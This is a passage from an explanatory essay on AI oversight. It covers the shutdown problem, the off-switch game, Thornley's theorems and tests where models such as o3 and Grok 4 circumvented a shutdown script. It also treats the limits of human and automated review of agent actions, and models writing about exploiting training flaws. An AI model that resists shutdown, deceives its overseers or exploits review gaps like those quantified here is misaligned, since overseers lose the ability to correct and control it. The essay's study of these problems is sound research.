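In the dispute over the bank account, it makes no difference how much cleverer Alice is than the judge. The gap in ability matters when the judge can make mistakes. If the judge is wrong about 100 steps in a million, a dishonest debater who places an error at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting one of those steps, but a debater who understands the judge well enough to find them can win every time. A larger gap can therefore make oversight much worse, but only on tasks where the judge has weaknesses to exploit.

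In the proofs by Yao and Nayebi, the high resource requirements come from the task, either from demanding near-perfect safety, from the number of objectives or from the number of possible states. None of the bounds includes the difference in ability between the checker and the system.

Debate also depends on the gap in ability between the two debaters. The judge can be weak because a strong opponent finds the errors for her. If the debaters collude against her, or if the honest one can't keep up with the dishonest one, she is left with arguments she can't evaluate alone. Doubly-efficient debate reduces the risk that the honest debater can't keep up, but only when an honest debater could carry out the reasoning with a reasonable amount of computation.

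It is therefore not a law that a weaker checker can't oversee a stronger system, since the coloured balls and the bank account are counterexamples. A more plausible, narrower claim is that a fixed checker will miss more of a stronger system's faults on tasks where individual steps are hard to judge. That could well be a real tendency, although the four games give it only mixed support.

Designers can also change what kind of task the checker faces. If a trading agent reports only its yearly profit, its owner can't tell skill from luck or fraud. If the agent must record every trade with its price and time, she can check any disputed entry against the exchange's records.

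## Whether a useful agent will accept being switched off

A checker who finds a fault must still be able to stop the system. Most software is easy to stop because it can't notice or affect the off switch. An agent that can predict what people will do and act on that prediction might interfere, depending partly on its goal.

### Why a goal gives a reason to stay on

A robot on its way to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off. It needs no fear of death for this to affect its choices. If it always picks the action most likely to produce coffee, and blocking the switch makes coffee more likely, it blocks the switch. The same reasoning works for most goals, so theorists call staying on "instrumentally convergent", meaning that it is a useful step towards many different ends. (What an agent "wants" or "prefers" is shorthand here for how it chooses.)

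Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Corrigibility* (2015) that simple agents are easy to stop. Stopping an agent becomes difficult once it has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling its shutdown code, deceiving its programmers or building new agents without a shutdown button. Capability therefore gives an agent the means to resist shutdown but doesn't determine whether it will have a reason to.

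Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show in 2021 that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being off, and we give each state a random value. Being off is the best state in one case in ten, or one in 100 if the agent can reach 100 states. The counting is sound, but developers don't pick goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how the actual agent will behave.

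Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a related objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, which means that training doesn't constrain how the agent behaves in new situations. Thorstad counters that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one.

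### What Soares and colleagues asked for

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They ask for at least four things:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds.

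Researchers have studied a shutdown button as a small version of the problem. The agent should do its normal work until somebody presses the button and then shut down, without trying to influence whether anyone presses it. An obvious design gives the agent one reward for its work if nobody presses the button and another for shutting down if somebody does.

Suppose the work is worth 100 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can give up 10 units of work either to hide a fault, which cuts that chance to 10%, or to misbehave, which raises it to 90%. Its expected payoffs are then as follows.

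| Payoff for shutting down | Work openly | Hide the fault | Provoke a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 83 | 27 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 |

The agent deceives people to stay on if the shutdown payoff is too low, and may do harm on purpose to make them press the shutdown button if it is too high. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur whenever manipulative actions are available. In this example, the agent avoids both failures only if the payoff is between 77.5 and 102.5. That range exists because manipulation carries a penalty, without which only a payoff of exactly 100 would work.

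Their remedy in the simple case is to set the shutdown payoff equal to the most the agent could get by working, so that it has no reason to cause or prevent shutdown. Stuart Armstrong proposed a general method for keeping an agent indifferent in this way. But indifference doesn't satisfy everything on the list, because an indifferent agent gains nothing by repairing a broken button. Obeying the button is also not the same as being off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model the two separately and count a system as shut down only if any subagents it created have shut down too.

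Soares and colleagues also considered penalizing the agent for deception and for blocking the button. They rejected this because the agent would still gain by misleading people in ways that the definition of "deception" failed to cover, so it would have an incentive to look for loopholes. They wanted a design in which the agent never has that incentive.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to benefit a person but isn't sure what she wants. The robot can take an action immediately without asking her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer by proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

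Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 to her and a 0.3 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If she always judges correctly, deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

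0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e.

This beats acting at once as long as e is below 0.3. Other beliefs and stakes give other limits.

| Chance the action is good | Value if bad | Act at once | Defer | Deferring is best while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −10 | 4 | 7 − 10e | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | −10 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | −10 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | −1,000 | −0.1 | 9.9 − 19.9e | about 0.50 |

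In the first three rows, the more confident the robot is, the more reliable the person must be before it will defer. In the last row, the robot is as confident as in the third, but a mistake would be a hundred times worse. Acting at once therefore has a negative expected value, so the robot's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off. Deferring is better than switching off even if the person is wrong almost half the time.

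These relations are exact, but the model doesn't fix their inputs. Better tools can lower her error rate, and designers can influence how confident the robot is. Capability doesn't appear in the formulas. Greater capability could make the robot more certain, which lowers the limit on e, or give it actions with larger possible losses, which raises the limit.

Within the model, the human sometimes does better when the robot bypasses her. If e is 0.1 and the robot is right to be 95% confident, she gets 9 if it acts at once and 8.5 if it defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot can leave her worse off. If it is 95% confident when the true chance is 70%, it acts at once and she gets 4, when deferring would have given her 6.

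#### People who err less when more is at stake

The original paper proves that if the person is perfectly rational, the robot never loses by deferring to her, and gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. It then considers a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, she wrongly allows an action worth −10 about 27% of the time but almost never allows one worth −1,000. Assuming that she rarely makes serious mistakes is generous, since a disastrous plan may be harder to recognise than a slightly bad one.

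If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × R − |μ| × C.

R is how sharply, on average, her chance of allowing the action rises with its value. C is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done without her. More uncertainty therefore favours deferring only if her decisions respond to the action's true value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the bell curve and the pattern of mistakes, and proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

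Designers might try to get a robot to defer by making it very unsure of itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, adding uncertainty kept strengthening the robot's incentive to defer, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More doubt therefore made an overconfident robot more useful, but doubt beyond what the evidence supported made it less useful. Usefulness fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from. This is a trade-off between performance and oversight, but it comes from simulations of one simple game, and designers can avoid it by giving the robot accurate beliefs.

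#### When the robot won't defer

The philosopher Sven Neth argued in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that a robot might not value learning what people want, and that even if it does, it may not be certain of learning their actual preferences. The first point depends on the robot's decision rule. The proof for a perfectly rational person works like a standard theorem that free information never hurts someone who maximises expected value, but an agent that follows a different rule, such as giving extra weight to the worst outcome, can prefer to stay ignorant. The second point has a similar effect to the error rate e, because the robot gains less by waiting for her choice if that choice is a poor guide to what she wants.

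In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They also acknowledge that a robot that could learn from other sources might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can have new reasons to disable its off switch when it and the person each see only part of the situation. Suppose a robot wants to delete some old files and knows that a backup exists. The person doesn't know about the backup and would reasonably stop the deletion. The robot therefore expects to get nothing by deferring, even though the person is rational and they both want the same thing. The robot could tell her about the backup, but that helps only if she can check the claim or has reason to trust it.

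### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game assumes that the agent is trying to benefit the person. Thornley (2024) does not assume this in *The shutdown problem*, and proves three theorems about which general features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with a shutdown button.

One theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what would happen after shutdown. Most of the theorem's six conditions are modest. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and must prefer a higher chance of an outcome it likes better. The condition most open to challenge is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with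 the button.

Training the agent to dislike tampering would break that condition. Thornley doubts this could give much assurance. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy button, threaten people or enlist another agent. Its aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog, for example, wants to eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. An agent with some regard for people would similarly treat an urgent request as evidence of danger, and might also object to disobeying it. Thornley argues that it may be hard to build agents that always do what people want, but Thorstad points out that an agent could fall well short of that and still stop when people warn it of a catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to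 predict disaster, but Thornley's practical worry remains because people would still have to find out how strong the agent's regard for them is.

#### Useful agents have many preferences

The next theorem suggests that useful agents will often care whether they stay on. It relies on completeness, the condition that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

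Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between 0 and 5 in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it must prefer a long run with 5 to the short run with 3, because it prefers a long run with 5 to a long run with 4. Each short run can therefore be tied with at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent can be indifferent in at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

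#### Patience against shutdownability

Thornley's last theorem is about whether an agent would spend the time and resources needed to block its shutdown button. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later, so it may find blocking the button worthwhile.

Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover no facts now and 101 at the next step than 50 now and none at the next step. Suppose it is also indifferent between discovering nothing in a step and being off for that step. Then it would rather discover nothing now and 101 facts at the next step than discover 50 now and be shut down, so it is willing to give up 50 facts now to prevent the shutdown.

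A more patient agent will give up more to stay on. An agent might, for example, be able to discover 100 facts at every later step and value each step at a fixed fraction of the one before. Staying on is then worth 100 facts to it now if the fraction is 0.5, 900 if it is 0.9, and 9,900 if it is 0.99. Thornley concludes that patience trades off against shutdownability, and that usefulness does too, because impatient agents are less useful.

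The theorem is about how much the agent would give up to interfere with the button, so whether it interferes also depends on how much it would have to give up. If blocking the button means giving up 1,000 facts, the agent with a fraction of 0.9 leaves it alone and the one with 0.99 blocks it. Thornley regards it as an open question whether people can always keep the required sacrifice large enough. That would depend on how the button is engineered as well as on how patient the agent is.

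### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley's results on usefulness and patience both depend on completeness, which rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. A person choosing between two very different careers may prefer neither, and still prefer neither if one employer adds £10 to the salary. This is a gap rather than exact indifference, because if she were exactly indifferent, the extra £10 would decide her choice.

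Thornley proposes training agents to have gaps of this kind, with preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs of one short and one long run. It would then have a reason to work well however long it runs, and plausibly no reason to use any resources to change the run's length. The theorems don't apply to such an agent, so they are at most lawlike constraints on agents with complete preferences.

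Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button changes how long a run lasts. Their reward penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing the same run length. They score agents on neutrality, which is highest when an agent chooses each available length equally often, and on usefulness, which is the share of available coins an agent collects given the length it chose. The agents learned to do well on both.

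*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this to larger neural networks and language models. On test grids, its grid-world agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gave them a new kind of problem in which they could pay to influence when they would be shut down.

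| Model | Average chance of paying to influence shutdown, before / after | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 / 0.30 | 59% / 1% |
| Llama | 0.42 / 0.23 | 53% / 0% |

The apparent near-complete success in the right-hand column is compatible with frequent interference, since a model that pays 30% of the time on every prompt would score 0% there. A version of the study with four language models, described in the post *Towards shutdownable agents*, found more modest effects. Compared with models trained with a conventional reward, the share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower, and 17 to 27 points lower on a follow-up test where the expected gain from influencing shutdown was low. The team calls its results early evidence. They come from small models and artificial choices, and none of the agents had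 a real shutdown button to tamper with.

#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that this training carries a high safety tax, which the usefulness score does not reflect. Suppose an agent can choose between a short run with 1 coin and a long run with 2. An ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 2 coins. A neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 1.5, but gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects every coin available in the run it chose. If the long run has 100 coins, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral one averages 50.5.

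The loss in coins has no upper limit, as Thorstad says, but with two equally likely run lengths it is never more than half of what the ordinary agent collects. The loss also arises only when the agent can influence how long it runs, so there is none if people decide that. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The loss of usefulness in practice would depend on how often an agent has to keep itself running to finish its job, which we can't learn from the grid worlds.

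### Putting deference first

Other researchers keep the agent's preferences complete and change what it values. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that removes an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, however advanced the agent is. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, something else may be strong enough to break it.

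*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving an agent several separate objectives in strict order of priority. Deferring to people and keeping the off switch available come first, and the task comes last. If the agent can never earn more than 1 point from the task and always loses 10 points for failing to defer, no success at the task can make resistance worthwhile. The agent can still do its best at the task whenever nobody intervenes.

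If their assumptions hold, proofs of this kind disprove any claim that no useful agent could accept shutdown. The weak point is probably the measure of deference. If the agent learns that measure imperfectly, some actions may score well and still undermine the people in charge. Soares and colleagues saw the same problem with penalties for deception.

### What existing models do

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen language models in a study that Thorstad discusses at length. Each model worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut the model down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown and kept answering questions 88% to 95% of the time.

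The results depended heavily on the instructions, which weakens them as evidence that more capable models resist shutdown more. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the prompt also said that this instruction took priority over all others. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply. The models may have been following the order to finish the problems rather than trying to preserve themselves.

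The results show that the same model can resist shutdown nearly always or almost never, with no change in its capability. But the task was harmless and the models, from 2025, had no strong reason to stay on, so an agent with a lot to gain from resisting might behave differently.

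## Human review when agents act on their own

An agent that always accepts shutdown can still do harm if nobody notices a fault in time. Human reviewers read more slowly than software acts, and they get tired. Many writers conclude that people cannot both let an agent act freely and supervise it properly.

### The paradox of autonomy and supervision

An agent that takes many steps without asking can make a mistake in the first one and build on it for an hour, so it seems to need more supervision than an agent that stops after each step. But it gives its supervisor less time to look at each step. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) want people to keep the final say however autonomous a system becomes, but they also hold that autonomous systems act too fast for people to supervise them directly.

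Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for high-risk uses to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of the temptation to trust the system too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, compared more than 40 regulatory documents and found what they call a "human oversight paradox", in which duties of human control conflict with the systems' autonomy.

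The conflict is unavoidable only if human control means approving each action, which Article 14 doesn't generally require. Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight measures have to suit the risk, the context and the level of autonomy, so a provider could plausibly comply with good logs, alarms and a working stop button. But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which is harder to judge. A stop button doesn't help an overseer who doesn't know when to press it, and Article 14 doesn't specify how many faults she may miss.

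### Levels of autonomy

Long before language models, engineers ranked machines by how much they leave to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these rankings to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. A single scale like this has the trade-off built in, because giving the machine more control always means leaving the person less.

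The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that automation and human control are separate scales, and that a good design can score high on both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but its owner frames the picture, decides when to take it and can delete it.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capability. They describe an agent that has to report on the economic effects of generative AI. Its model and tools stay the same, but its autonomy depends on the role its designers give the user.

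| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the plan and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but not make them directly |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off |
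| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs and press an emergency off switch |

Control falls as autonomy rises on this scale because Feng and colleagues define autonomy as acting without the user's involvement. But some oversight remains even at level 5. They also show that a formal approval step may add little. They argue that an agent that needs only one click from its user before it can earn money on its own is about as risky as one that needs no click.

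Their proposed test of autonomy partly measures capability, so it separates the two less cleanly than their definition does. An evaluator gives the agent more and more help until it passes a set of tasks, and the least help it needs determines its autonomy level. A stronger model would need less help and get a higher level, even if it consulted its user just as often. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scale, by Morris and colleagues, on which higher levels of autonomy become possible as systems become more generally capable. Autonomy can still be a design choice, since capability can make it practical to leave an agent alone without forcing anyone to do so.

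Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, also consider an agent's reach, meaning the information and tools it can use. They argue that designers can't set reach and autonomy independently in practice, because an agent that works alone has fewer of its errors corrected. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries to a dashboard can run almost unattended, since it can't alter any official record. An agent that files contracts by itself is much harder to justify. They support this with reasoning rather than measurements, but their argument explains why two agents at the same level of autonomy may need very different amounts of review.

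### How much one reviewer can see

In a hypothetical office, an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer can check 60. If she picks them at random, she checks 10% of all actions, including about 10% of those that can't be undone.

Now suppose 30 of the 600 actions are irreversible, and a filter flags 27 of them along with 30 harmless ones. The reviewer has time to check all 57, so she sees 90% of the irreversible actions without working any faster, and the agent is just as autonomous as before.

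Replace the agent with one that is ten times faster and does the same mix of work. The filter now flags 270 irreversible actions and 300 harmless ones every hour. She can check 60 of these 570, or 10.5%, so she sees 10.5% of 90%, which is about 9.5% of the irreversible actions. In general, if the filter flags a share r of the irreversible actions, F is the total number of flagged actions per hour and C is how many she can check, then

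coverage = r × C/F when F is larger than C, and r otherwise.

Designers can respond to the faster agent by improving the filter or by making more actions reversible, for example by having the agent save drafts instead of sending messages.

| Arrangement | Irreversible actions per hour | Flagged per hour | Share of irreversible actions she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 actions, random review | 30 | none | 10% |
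| 600 actions, filter | 30 | 57 | 90% |
| 6,000 actions, random review | 300 | none | 1% |
| 6,000 actions, same filter | 300 | 570 | 9.5% |
| 6,000 actions, a tenth of the false alarms | 300 | 300 | 18% |
| 6,000 actions, nine in ten irreversible actions made reversible | 30 | 341 | 16% |
| 6,000 actions, both changes | 30 | 58 | 90% |

Neither change helps much alone. Even with a filter that removed every false alarm, she could check only 60 of the 300 irreversible actions, or 20%. If only the number of irreversible actions falls, she spends most of her time on false alarms. Making both changes restores the original 90%.

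The office could also hire more reviewers. It would need ten to keep up with 570 flagged actions an hour, so the cost of review would rise roughly in proportion to the agent's speed. Or it could make the agent stop at every flagged action until the reviewer checks it. She would again see 90% of the irreversible actions, but the agent would manage only about 630 actions an hour and lose nearly all of its extra speed. With a given filter and a single reviewer, the office has to trade speed against coverage.

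None of this depends directly on how capable the agent is. A more capable agent that finished the same job in a tenth of the steps would be easier to review, unless each step became harder to understand. The table also assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad action when she sees one.

### What people miss when machines do the work

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why that assumption is risky. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator has to take over in emergencies but gets little practice in ordinary operation. The rest of the time she monitors a process in which almost nothing happens, and people can't watch attentively for much more than half an hour. Bainbridge also saw a problem that now worries people about AI. If a computer makes the decisions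 because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person can't check in real time that it is deciding correctly.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used Kendall's tau, which is +1 if a measure always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no consistent direction. With more automation, performance was better in routine work (+0.51) but worse after the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). People were also less aware of what was going on (−0.29), and their workload tended to fall, though less clearly (−0.24). These figures measure how consistent the direction was across the experiments, not how large the losses were.

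The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In medicine, this is the step from suggesting a diagnosis to recommending a treatment. Most AI agents choose actions. Onnasch and colleagues came close to calling the trade-off a law when they concluded that a division of labour can serve either routine performance or readiness for failure, but not both.

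Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that this claim is too strong for the evidence. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Automation made routine performance worse in one of those four, better in another and no different in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how people coped after a breakdown, and it found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator became more aware of the situation as automation increased.

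One experiment on recovery among professionals can't show that the trade-off disappears outside the laboratory. Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* and argues that simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others can answer some of the criticism. The trade-off has held up in several kinds of laboratory task, but we don't yet know whether it holds for experts in complex jobs.

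Some of the losses may come from particular designs. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes them largely to designers fixing in advance which tasks the machine does, when a system could instead hand some work back to keep the operator involved. What people do with their spare attention also matters. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), drivers who turned to other tasks became less aware of the road than in manual driving. Drivers can do this in a highly automated car, but with only cruise control they still have to watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed, with some studies reporting many more glances away from the road and others a workload much like that of manual driving.

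### How people supervise AI agents at work

Pilots and drivers have to take over a moving vehicle, while a programmer can usually stop an AI agent and think. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops.)

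Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The study counted approvals and interruptions but didn't measure how many faults users missed, so we can't tell from it whether their oversight got better or worse.

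The longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, and then became somewhat shorter. This is some evidence that autonomy doesn't simply follow capability. Habits, tasks and product design probably explain part of the change.

When agents built by Anthropic's customers worked on the simplest tasks, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions, but on complex tasks the figure was only 67%. An AI model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Supervision was less common on the tasks where mistakes are presumably harder to spot, although some customers may have reviewed the finished work where Anthropic couldn't observe it.

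#### More code than people can read

Software companies normally have a colleague review each proposed code change, called a pull request, before they adopt it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

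| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, so the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

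He and colleagues couldn't observe the quality of review directly. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same code repository than a new feature. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but both measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The review figures also come from a before-and-after comparison at one company that was unusually keen on AI. Pull requests marked as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month, which suggests that the volume of code mattered more than whether a person or AI wrote it.

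Open-source projects show a similar pattern with more exceptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI-written pull requests appeared in the data, and it later fell below 30%. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and developers with little stake in the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

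#### A test of whether reviewers notice

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous request from an agent. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with an agent that asked for permission as it went. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

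Combined with the office arithmetic, these results are discouraging. A reviewer who sees 90% of the irreversible actions and refuses 13.6% of the dangerous ones she sees stops about 12% of all the dangerous irreversible actions. At 60 checks an hour, she will have reviewed more than 50 requests before her first hour is over.

The human reviewers added almost nothing to the automated check in this test, catching only six of the 116 commands it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to those of the check, they would have caught about 16, so the same commands may have been hard for both to recognise. With so few caught, though, the shortfall could be partly chance.

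Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose, and real users may take more care. Also, blocking 89% of dangerous commands is impressive only if the check lets most safe ones through, which this comparison didn't measure. The experiment is still good evidence that frequent, routine approval requests are a poor form of oversight.

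### What is fixed and what designers can change

A person can read only so many actions in an hour. If she has to look at each irreversible action separately, the share she can cover is at most her hourly capacity divided by the number of those actions per hour, whatever software helps her choose which ones to review. This limit belongs to the second grade of claim, which holds under stated conditions. Human reading speed won't change much, but designers can change how many actions need a separate look.

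Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 6,000 actions an hour would take 48 irreversible ones, which one reviewer could check if the filter found them all with no more than 12 false alarms. The agent could also save changes as drafts and let a person commit them, a method that Safin and Balta call write staging. They treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, because human approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover. Reversibility gives people time to notice a fault from its effects and repair it, though it doesn't help the reviewer read faster. This works for a broken web page, but not for a subtle error that nobody notices until after the draft is committed.

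Reviewers' attention is also limited, but how much a decision gets depends on how designers present it. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with. Still, a reviewer probably gives one plan more thought than the fiftieth command, and reviewing the plan catches a bad idea before the agent acts on it. Safin and Balta describe two other ways to decide when a human reviews the agent's work. A fixed checkpoint always stops the agent at the same step, while an escalation happens when the agent judges that it has reached its limits. Escalation takes less of the reviewer's time, but it fails when the agent is confident and wrong.

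Careful reviewers may prefer to check selectively. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every mark but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops didn't measure whether selective checking finds more errors, but it resembles what the filter does in the office example.

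Automated checks loosen the limit most, because software can examine every action at the agent's own speed. People then have to make sure the checks work, which brings back the problem of shared mistakes between AI systems and their checkers. Random sampling is a slow way to test the checks. In the original office, the filter leaves 543 actions unflagged each hour, including three irreversible ones it should have caught, and the reviewer has time to check three of the 543. She would find a missed action about once every 60 working hours. A company can learn much faster by planting known dangerous actions, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and counting how many get past the filter and how many get past the reviewer.

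## Whether written reasoning stays informative as models improve

An automated check can read both an agent's actions and the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it acts. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the agent is tidying up or removing evidence, but the text before it may show the reason. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models often write openly about exploiting flaws in their training or obeying instructions hidden on a website, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

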